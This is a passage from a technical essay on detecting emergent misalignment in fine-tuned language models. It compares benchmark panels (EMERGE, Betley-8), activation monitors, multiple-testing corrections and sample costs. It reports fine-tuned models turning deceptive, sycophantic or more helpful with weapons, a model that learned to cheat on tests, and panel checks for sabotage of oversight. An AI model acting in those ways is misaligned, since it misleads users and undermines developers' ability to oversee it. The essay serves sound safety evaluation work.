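The denominator is how much worse the behaviour could have become. A Δ of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now misbehaves every time, and a negative value means the behaviour improved. If deception rises from 0.60 to 0.80, it has risen by half of the possible 0.40, so Δ is 0.5. If anti-human sentiment rises from 0 to 0.20, the raw increase is the same, but Δ is only 0.2. A model's aggregate shift is the average of its Δ values across the behaviours.

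The table gives the aggregate and five of the eight shifts, averaged over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Aggregate | Deception | Discrimination | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Weapons help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.036 |
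| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Most of the models got worse on most behaviours, but by very different amounts. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of one behaviour getting worse almost on its own. Its deception score rose by 0.425, more than Qwen3-8B's did, while its scores for discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy hardly changed.

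The matched benign controls indicate that the bad answers caused these changes. The aggregate shift averaged −0.023 for fine-tunes on harmless answers and 0.233 for fine-tunes on harmful ones. Insecure code has only a less closely matched control, secure code, whose shift reached 0.275 in Ministral. No other control exceeded 0.090.

Lost ability is another possible explanation, at least for the four behaviours that the judges score against a reference answer. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, which may explain some of its very high score. Across all the fine-tunes, however, the correlation between lost ability and the shift on each of these behaviours was no stronger than 0.27.

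### One component holds most of the variation

The Betley-8 rate is a good measure of overall damage. Domingues and colleagues ran the eight questions on all 104 fine-tunes, and the rates correlated at 0.84 with the aggregate shift. With an extended set of 56 questions, the correlation was 0.90. The aggregate shifts of two fine-tunes differed by a median of 0.041 when their Betley-8 rates were identical and by 0.243 when their rates differed. So eight open-ended questions, none of them about résumés, vaccines or nerve gas, give a fair idea of how a model will do on thousands of items about specific harms.

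The team used principal component analysis to find out how many dimensions underlie the eight behaviours. Each fine-tune is a point with eight coordinates, one for each shift. The first component, PC1, is the weighted combination of the eight shifts along which the points differ most. Each later component, up to the eighth, is the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation along it.

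The first principal component (PC1) accounted for 77.5% of the variation. Its weights on the eight behaviours are all positive, between 0.24 and 0.39, so it is close to a plain average and measures how much worse a model became overall. A component made up mostly of deception accounted for another 9.8%, and one made up mostly of help with weapons accounted for 4.1%.

The participation ratio turns a list of eigenvalues into one figure for effective dimensionality:

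PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₈²)

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues, because a component with little variation adds less than a whole dimension. For eight behaviours, the ratio ranges from 1, when they are perfectly correlated, to 8, when they are uncorrelated and equally variable.

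The calculation is easier with shares of the total, because the top line is then 1. The three components above have shares of 0.775, 0.098 and 0.041. The other five hold the remaining 0.086, or about 0.017 each if they divide it equally. Squaring and adding gives

0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + 5 × 0.017² ≈ 0.601 + 0.010 + 0.002 + 0.001 ≈ 0.613

and 1/0.613 is 1.63, the figure that Domingues and colleagues report. When they shuffled the behaviour labels, which destroys any real connection between behaviours, the ratio averaged 7.38. They also repeated the analysis with raw increases in place of Δ and got 1.67, so the result doesn't depend on dividing by the room left.

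This is good evidence for a strong common component. The participation ratio of 1.63 adds little to that evidence, because it is calculated from squared shares and the 77.5% dominates the sum. With PC1 at 77.5%, the ratio has to fall between about 1.54 and 1.65, however the remaining 22.5% is distributed. It would be 1.54 if all of the remainder belonged to one important and entirely separate fault, and 1.65 if it were spread evenly over seven trivial ones. A screener therefore can't use the ratio to decide whether a second fault needs its own test.

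The behaviours can also shift more independently than a figure of 1.63 suggests. For eight standardised measurements, it corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.75 between two behaviours. Even with a correlation this high, a model's shift on one behaviour leaves about 44% of the variance in the other unexplained.

### Models with the same rate and different faults

Results from the same 104 fine-tunes support using a panel. The Betley-8 rate left 40.5% of the variance in the misalignment profiles unexplained. It predicted anti-human sentiment, hallucination and abusive content fairly well, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.76 and 0.79, but R² was 0.43 for sycophancy and 0.28 for deception.

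Domingues and colleagues then found the behaviour that differed most within each of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical Betley-8 rates. The median of these largest differences was 0.28. The largest of eight differences would be positive even for two identical models, so the team also compared each fine-tune with itself on different random samples of items, which gave 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Among those pairs, the largest difference was in deception 63% of the time and in discrimination 21% of the time.

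Many of these ties are probably between two models that both scored zero, since exact agreement is unlikely at any other rate. Fifty models with a score of zero would form 1,225 pairs by themselves. Ties at zero make the finding more important for screening, because a Betley-8 screen would pass both models. At the other end of the scale, five fine-tunes with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 had very similar profiles, perhaps because models that bad have little room left to differ. A single rate is therefore least informative about models that look clean or only slightly misaligned, which are the hardest for a developer to decide on.

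Two datasets had an average Betley-8 rate of 0.00 over the eight models but still changed the models' behaviour. Insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, and wrong maths answers shifted deception by 0.31. Insecure code is the dataset without a properly matched control, so some of that shift may come from training on code of any kind. The maths dataset has a matched control, but deception is the hardest of the eight behaviours to interpret.

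The Betley-8 rate can also rank datasets in the wrong order. Training on sycophancy and on hallucination gave aggregate shifts of 0.33 and 0.31, more than twice the shift from wrong financial advice, but their Betley-8 rates were 0.17 and 0.08, below the 0.18 for financial advice. Those two aggregates are probably a little high, because so few items survived for these datasets that they cover only five behaviours and leave out sycophancy and help with weapons, which usually shift least. Across all thirteen datasets, the two measures ordered 21% of pairs differently.

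These results show that Betley-8 is an incomplete summary, but they don't show that every single score would be inadequate. Using 56 questions instead of eight reduced the unexplained share of the variation from 40.5% to 35.8%. PC1 left only 22.5% unexplained, although that figure isn't strictly comparable because it comes from data with the differences between datasets removed. A better single score could reduce the loss, some of which probably comes from using only eight questions to estimate the common component. It couldn't eliminate the loss, because the rest comes from behaviours that move separately.

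Domingues and colleagues never put the Betley questions to the original models, so they were comparing an absolute rate after training with a change from before to after. This matters little if the original models scored close to zero, as GPT-4o did. A more serious limit on these comparisons is that the team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, with one random seed. The 0.07 accounts for chance in the choice of test items, but not for chance in the training. If two runs on the same data, from the same starting model, would differ by 0.15 on some behaviour, then part of the 0.28 is due to chance, and a profile is less a property of the dataset than it appears to be.

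### How far to trust the deception scores

Much of the argument for a panel rests on the results for deception. Deception shifted the most in nine of the thirteen datasets, makes up almost all of one component, and accounts for most of the difference between models with the same rate.

Deception stands out partly because of how Δ is calculated. The original models already gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the items, so the rate had little room to rise, and Δ magnifies each increase. Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425, for example, corresponds to a raw increase of 12 percentage points. Averaged over all the models, deception rose by about 21 points, slightly less than anti-human sentiment, which rose by about 23. Yet the average Δ was 0.43 for deception and 0.23 for anti-human sentiment. Both scales are valid, but the raw increase is more useful to a developer estimating how many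 more users will get a deceptive answer.

The judges were also weakest on deception and help with weapons, the two behaviours that stand apart from PC1. One person labelled a sample of answers by hand, and the team measured each judge's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On deception, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.44 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36. On help with weapons, both scored 0.30. These were each judge's two lowest scores of the eight. A noisy measurement correlates less with everything else, so poor judging could make these behaviours look more independent than they are.

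Noise can't explain all of the deception result. Harmful fine-tunes exceeded their controls by 0.543 on deception, the widest gap for any behaviour, and random errors by a judge would affect both groups alike. The two sources of deception items also gave similar shifts, 0.451 and 0.400. The evidence for a separate component for help with weapons is much weaker. Its gap from the controls is only 0.063, and it looks important partly because the analysis uses correlations, which remove differences in scale. In EMERGE, an average shift of 0.04 in help with weapons therefore has as much influence as one of 0.43 in deception. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, also uses correlations so that differences in scale between questions don't affect the result.

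Behaviors grouped under a single entry can also change separately. EMERGE has three groups of sycophancy items. Models became more likely to tailor answers to a user's stated politics (0.248) and to accept a wrong assertion (0.125), but no more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure (0.005). This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' evidence that sycophancy is several distinct behaviors, and means even an eight-part profile hides some detail.

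### What the 1.63 leaves out

Before looking for components, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the eight models trained on it. They wanted to know how behaviours go together within a fine-tuning run, without mixing in the differences between datasets. But the subtraction leaves only the differences between starting models. The 1.63 therefore describes whether a model that became unusually discriminatory after training on a given dataset also became unusually deceptive, abusive and so on. It doesn't measure whether different datasets produce different faults.

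An invented example with two behaviours shows how much this can matter.

| Fine-tune | Deception | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 on dataset A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 on dataset A | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Model 1 on dataset B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 on dataset B | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning on dataset A mostly produces deception, and fine-tuning on dataset B mostly produces discrimination. The average scores are 0.5 for deception and 0.1 for discrimination with A, and the reverse with B. After subtracting these averages, model 1 is at +0.1 on both behaviours for both datasets, and model 2 is at −0.1. The two behaviours then correlate perfectly, and the effective dimensionality is 1. Before the subtraction, the correlation is −0.6 and the effective dimensionality is about 1.5. A developer who always starts from model 1 would get the same average across the two behaviours, 0.4, from either dataset,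 and could not tell from that average which fault the model had.

Screeners are usually in that developer's position. A company normally fine-tunes one or two base models on a series of different datasets, and it needs to know how many numbers describe the differences between those datasets. For EMERGE, only the figure within datasets is available. Answering the company's question would require subtracting each model's average instead of each dataset's, or subtracting neither. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' open-ended answers are, calculates the participation ratio within groups, between groups and for everything pooled. The pooled ratio isn't the sum of the other two, so each has to be calculated from the data.

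The eight models also differ in how much the training affected them. Ministral is near the top on almost every behaviour and Qwen3.8-27B is at zero on all of them, and this alone raises the correlations. Qwen3.8-27B's zeros may reflect its architecture rather than its character. In 48 of its 64 layers, it uses a different mechanism from ordinary attention. LoRA left that mechanism untouched, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that the training therefore affected the model less. If so, PC1 partly measures how strongly the training affected each model. Using one base model and fixed settings mostly removes that source of variation, so the remaining differences in profile would make up a larger share of the total.

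Ranking the eight models trained on insecure code by discrimination or by hallucination gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the aggregate, but deception had a correlation of −0.19 with the aggregate. That correlation was 0.12 for bad medical advice and also for political opinions. These figures are rough because each comes from only eight models, but they suggest that deception can be only weakly correlated with the aggregate on some datasets even when the average correlation is strong.

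The way the datasets were selected is another reason not to generalise the 1.63 to all fine-tuning. The team chose all thirteen because earlier work had found that they cause emergent misalignment, and where there was a choice they took the most blatant version. Fine-tunes that are all thoroughly bad can be expected to vary mainly in how bad they are. EMERGE's benign controls, by contrast, changed mainly on deception, where the average shift was −0.114, an improvement. Their average shifts on the other seven behaviours were all within 0.03 of zero. The selection also ruled out fine-tunes on harmless-looking data, such as the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues.

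### Other models and other traits

Researchers find a different number of dimensions when they study different models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a method from educational testing, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, to 134 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks also supplied items for EMERGE. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

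The 47% isn't directly comparable with EMERGE's 77.5%, because factor analysis counts only the variance that measurements share and so tends to give lower figures. The 47% also describes differences between finished models from many developers, some of whom deliberately made their models stricter than others did, rather than changes caused by fine-tuning. Still, the contrast shows that effective dimensionality depends on which models are analyzed.

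The number of dimensions also depends on the questions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found that one dimension was enough for many kinds of harm. All of those items test whether a model refuses. Half of EMERGE's behaviours also test refusal, which helps keep its dimensionality down. A panel with separate entries for praise, misleading reassurance and forgotten facts might well have more dimensions.

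The study closest to a screener's situation is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026). The team used prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to push three models towards each of 24 traits, from cooperation to spitefulness, and measured the effect on the other 23. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variance, so common patterns explain less of the structure than in EMERGE. This is partly because they removed test questions that overlapped with other traits. Again, the team did each training run only once.

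The side effects were about a quarter of the size of the intended change, and some came from training for traits that sound harmless. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics made them more spiteful. The pattern of side effects also depended on the training method. Side effects of fine-tuning in one model had a correlation of 0.71 with those of fine-tuning in the other models, but only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. Traits that change together under fine-tuning may therefore not do so under reinforcement learning.

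Hunter and colleagues also found that models tended to shift in certain characteristic ways regardless of the trait being trained, and Qwen3.5-9B moved back towards its base model. Across a collection of fine-tunes, a change like this would look like a strong common component. It could come from fine-tuning itself, in which case an axis that included it would flag harmless models. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found a similar problem when testing behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several real, benign datasets, and the usual test detected emergent misalignment. When they read the answers, they found that the test had counted several types of response that weren't emergent misalignment.

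## What a wide panel costs and how it can be combined with an axis

Each trait on a panel makes a harmless model more likely to fail by chance, and it adds prompts to run and answers to grade. A developer can calculate both the risk of false alarms and the extra work in advance. They are manageable for eight traits tested once before release, but very high if those traits are tested at every checkpoint. An internal axis takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, although it can't replace the panel.

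### False alarms from many tests

A behavioural test compares how often the original model and the fine-tuned one show some fault. Two samples of answers will differ slightly even if fine-tuning changed nothing. A test at the 5% error level therefore flags 5% of harmless models by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that a harmless model fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34 for eight tests, and 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79 for thirty.

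A developer who ran thirty uncorrected tests would flag about four out of five harmless fine-tunes. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall error level by the number of tests. With eight tests and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.625%, and the chance of any false alarm is just under 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged traits. Each of the m tests gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and flags that trait and all those before it. Suppose eight tests give 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Bonferroni flags only the first trait, while Benjamini–Hochberg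 flags the first four, because the fourth value, 0.021, is below 4 × 0.05/8 = 0.025.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to as many as 135 tests at once. In its method, one language model reads answers from before and after an intervention and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second model then tries to use the hypothesis to tell the two apart on new prompts. For a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses passed on a set of prompts about personality and values. Without a correction, about seven would have passed by luck even if the models were identical. Large changes were still detectable with the correction, and an average of 108 hypotheses passed for a model retrained on reasoning traces.

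The 34% figure assumes that chance errors on different traits are unrelated. That is roughly true of EMERGE, where each behaviour has its own prompts, but less so of trait directions, because the directions overlap and all the readings come from the same average activation. If eight readings had chance errors correlated at 0.75, a harmless model would fail at least one about 17% of the time, and Bonferroni would be stricter than necessary. The strong correlations between behaviours in EMERGE describe real changes in bad fine-tunes, so they don't reduce false alarms.

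### How many answers a panel needs

A stricter error level makes real changes harder to detect, so the developer needs more answers. To detect a rise in a fault from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, each model has to give about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. Here z_α reflects the error level (1.96 for 5%, 2.73 for 0.625%), and z_β reflects the power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise (0.84 for 80%). For a rise from 5% to 8%, the fraction is 0.1211/0.0009, or about 134.6. Multiplying by 2.80² gives about 1,055 answers at the 5% level. At the corrected level for eight tests, the figure is about 1,720.

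| Traits tested | Error level for each | Answers per trait, per model | Answers in total, per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 0.625% | 1,720 | 13,760 |
| 30 | 0.167% | 2,140 | 64,200 |

Going from one trait to thirty multiplies the total number of answers by about 60, mostly because there are more traits to measure. The number needed for each trait only doubles. The developer also needs the same number of answers from the original model, but can reuse them for every later fine-tune of it. These figures are for detecting changes in either direction. A developer who cares only about increases needs about 830 answers for a single trait, or 1,500 for each of eight.

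With 1,055 answers per trait, correcting the error level from 5% to 0.625% without collecting more answers reduces the chance of detecting the rise from 80% to about 53%. Such a correction is a poor choice when deciding whether to release a model, because missing a fault is then worse than raising a false alarm.

The number of answers needed also depends on how common the fault was before fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues report that the original Qwen3-32B gave deceptive answers to 57% of the deception items and almost no misaligned answers to the anti-human ones. At the 5% significance level, detecting a rise of three percentage points would take about 4,200 answers for deception but only about 250 for anti-human sentiment. A panel with the same number of prompts for every trait is therefore much more sensitive to some than to others.

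### Ten answers to one prompt

The formula counts independent answers, and ten answers to the same prompt are not independent. A model that flatters the user once on a given prompt will probably do so again. If a developer samples m answers to each prompt, N answers are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how much more alike answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). EMERGE's ten answers to each of about 400 prompts make 4,000 per behaviour. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 727. Sampling more answers hardly helps, because 400 prompts can never be worth more than 400/0.5 = 800 independent answers. It is better to write more prompts.

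The loss is smaller when both models answer the same prompts, as they do in EMERGE. A prompt that elicits a trait from one model usually elicits it from the other, so the prompt's effect partly cancels when the models are compared. But fine-tuning changes the answers to some prompts more than others, and that variation remains. Domingues and colleagues allow for it by resampling whole prompts, instead of single answers, when they calculate their margins of error. Pope and colleagues similarly keep all the answers to a prompt together when they divide their data, so that they don't test a hypothesis on near-copies of the answers it came from.

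These margins don't account for chance differences between training runs. This matters less for a developer deciding whether to release a finished model than for a study of a dataset's effects, because the developer is judging only that model, not others the same data might have produced.

### What an average catches and what a panel catches

The choice between one number and a panel affects detection. Suppose a developer tests eight traits before and after fine-tuning, with 400 independent answers per trait each time, and each fault initially appears in 5% of answers. The developer can average the eight rates and run one test at the 5% significance level, or test each trait separately at the 0.625% level.

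| Method | Chance of detection if all eight rise to 8% | Chance of detection if only one rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| One test on the average | over 99% | about 10% |
| Eight corrected tests | about 74% | about 16% |

The average is clearly better at detecting a broad change, because it pools all 3,200 answers. It nearly always misses a change in only one trait, because a three-point rise in that trait raises the average by less than 0.4 points. The panel isn't good at detecting such a change either, with so few answers per trait. With 1,720 answers per trait, the panel has an 80% chance of detecting it, while the average has only about a 29% chance.

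If a developer can collect only a few hundred answers per trait, a panel is unlikely to catch small, isolated changes. Larger changes are easier to detect. With 400 answers, a corrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 12%.

### Running costs

An activation monitor takes far less compute to run than a behavioural panel because the model only has to read the prompts and writes no answers for a judge to grade. The table compares Nghiem and colleagues' monitor with a full run of EMERGE.

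| Cost of testing one checkpoint | Activation monitor | Full EMERGE run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 115 | 3,202 |
| Answers written | 0 | up to 32,020 |
| Answers graded, counting both judges | 0 | up to 64,040 |

Using the monitor on a training run with 13 checkpoints, the number in the main experiments, would take 1,495 prompt readings. Running EMERGE at every checkpoint would take up to 416,000 answers.

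Once a model's activations are available, reading each extra trait takes only one more dot product. The developer finds each trait's direction once per model, using 300 activations. Nghiem and colleagues found that three directions (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) led to the same decisions as all seven on their held-out data, but dropping the other four would save little computation. Most of the work in a wide internal panel is checking that each direction tracks the behaviour it is named after. Nghiem and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple tests by combining all seven readings into one prediction with one threshold.

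Most of the effort in using the monitor goes into calibrating it before its first use. Learning how drift relates to misalignment in one model involved fine-tuning that model 12 times on four datasets and running the Betley test on 156 checkpoints. If each checkpoint gave 72 answers, as the final checkpoints did, the calibration required about 11,200 judged answers, roughly a third of a full EMERGE run. The calibration also has to include harmful fine-tunes, so a developer has to train some misaligned models on purpose. With both the bad-advice datasets and the extreme-sports dataset removed from a larger calibration set, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

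A monitor may need to be recalibrated when the model or the prompts that define the directions change. A monitor calibrated on four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The same monitor missed none in Phi-4, another model of that size, so a developer can't tell in advance whether it will work on a new model. Rewording the prompts raised the miss rate on the original models from 1.8% to 8.8%.

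Longer training caused false alarms. An alarm based only on the main component of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints in harmless runs on 5,000 examples. Adding the training step to the formula and a long harmless run to the calibration data reduced that to under 3% in all four models. The monitor saves the most money for a company that fine-tunes the same base model many times with similar settings. For a single fine-tune, calibration would probably cost more than running a panel.

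### A two-stage screen

The costs suggest using the axis often and the panel rarely. A screen that combines them could work as follows.

1. Before training, the developer reads the training data and lists the traits it could plausibly change. The developer also fixes the prompts, error levels and smallest rise worth detecting, so that the results can't influence these choices.
2. The original model answers the panel's prompts to provide a baseline, and the developer calibrates the axis if no suitable calibration exists.
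3. During training, the developer reads the axis at every checkpoint. If it crosses the threshold, a short behavioural test such as Betley-8 follows, and the developer decides whether to stop and inspect the data.
4. Before release, the final model takes the full panel, whatever the axis showed.
5. The developer retests any flagged trait on new prompts and, where possible, compares the model with a matched benign control.

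The third step should save time, but it may not give much warning. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised its alarm at the same checkpoint as the Betley test in 16 of 24 dangerous runs, earlier in four and later in four.

Retesting can also control false alarms. If the developer runs all eight tests at the 5% level, then retests the flagged traits at 5% on new prompts, a harmless model has only about a 2% chance of failing any trait twice. Most harmless models need no retest, so this adds little work on average. But a real fault must also be detected twice, which has a 64% chance of happening if each test has 80% power. The developer can compensate with a larger second sample, or treat a failed first test as a reason to read the answers even if the retest is clean.

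Choosing traits by their connection to the data reduces the number of answers the panel needs. Four traits need about 6,000 answers, compared with 13,760 for eight. If the data makes a chatbot sound warmer, the panel should test agreement with false beliefs and plain factual accuracy, both of which got worse in the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues. If the data teaches a model new product facts, the panel should include questions about related facts that the model already knew. If automated tests score the training task, the panel should check for cheating, deception about tools and sabotage of oversight.

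This choice relies on the developer to guess the side effects, and some are hard to guess. For example, Hunter, Terry and colleagues found that training for cooperation made models more punitive. A few traits should therefore stay on every panel regardless of the data. Sycophancy is an obvious candidate after the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without testing for it.

### When the first stage stays silent

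Nghiem and colleagues propose to reduce testing by running behavioural tests only when the monitor raises an alarm. This works if the axis responds to every fault that matters, but the panel won't run on a model whose faults the axis misses. Suppose the axis has a 10% chance of responding to an isolated rise in sycophancy, and the panel has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the panel runs only after an alarm, and the two chances are independent, the screen will catch the fault 8% of the time. Running the panel on every release candidate would catch it at least 80% of the time.

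Such a screen could miss models like EMERGE's insecure-code and wrong-maths fine-tunes, whose behaviour shifted while their average Betley-8 rate stayed at zero. A monitor trained to predict that rate should give these models a low reading if it works correctly. An internal axis that doesn't depend on the Betley questions might do better, as the toxic persona latent did on a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat. But nobody has measured that latent in a model whose only fault is sycophancy.

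Nghiem and colleagues compared the monitor's predictions with a separate safety score based on 140 prompts, 20 for each of their seven traits. The two agreed on whether a checkpoint was dangerous 96.4% of the time. This shows that the monitor tracks general damage on a test other than the Betley questions, but it provides little evidence about isolated faults. The safety score averages all seven traits, so a fault confined to one of them could change it by at most a seventh. The test models were also fine-tuned on data from emergent misalignment research, not on data likely to change a single trait.

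The panel also misses traits that nobody thought to include. Pope and colleagues made ten small edits to a Llama 3 model's factual knowledge, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts, a trait no developer would have put on a panel. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test that scores only the model's "yes" or "no" answers showed almost no change.

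An open-ended comparison of this kind could therefore run alongside the panel before release. Generating and checking each hypothesis costs about $0.09, or about $12 for 135. Pope and colleagues recommend the method for audits after training, not for continuous monitoring. Its results depend on the prompts. The Harry Potter model showed no differences on personality prompts, but on prompts about people and other named subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed. That model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong. The method also compares typical answers, so it can miss a rare fault.
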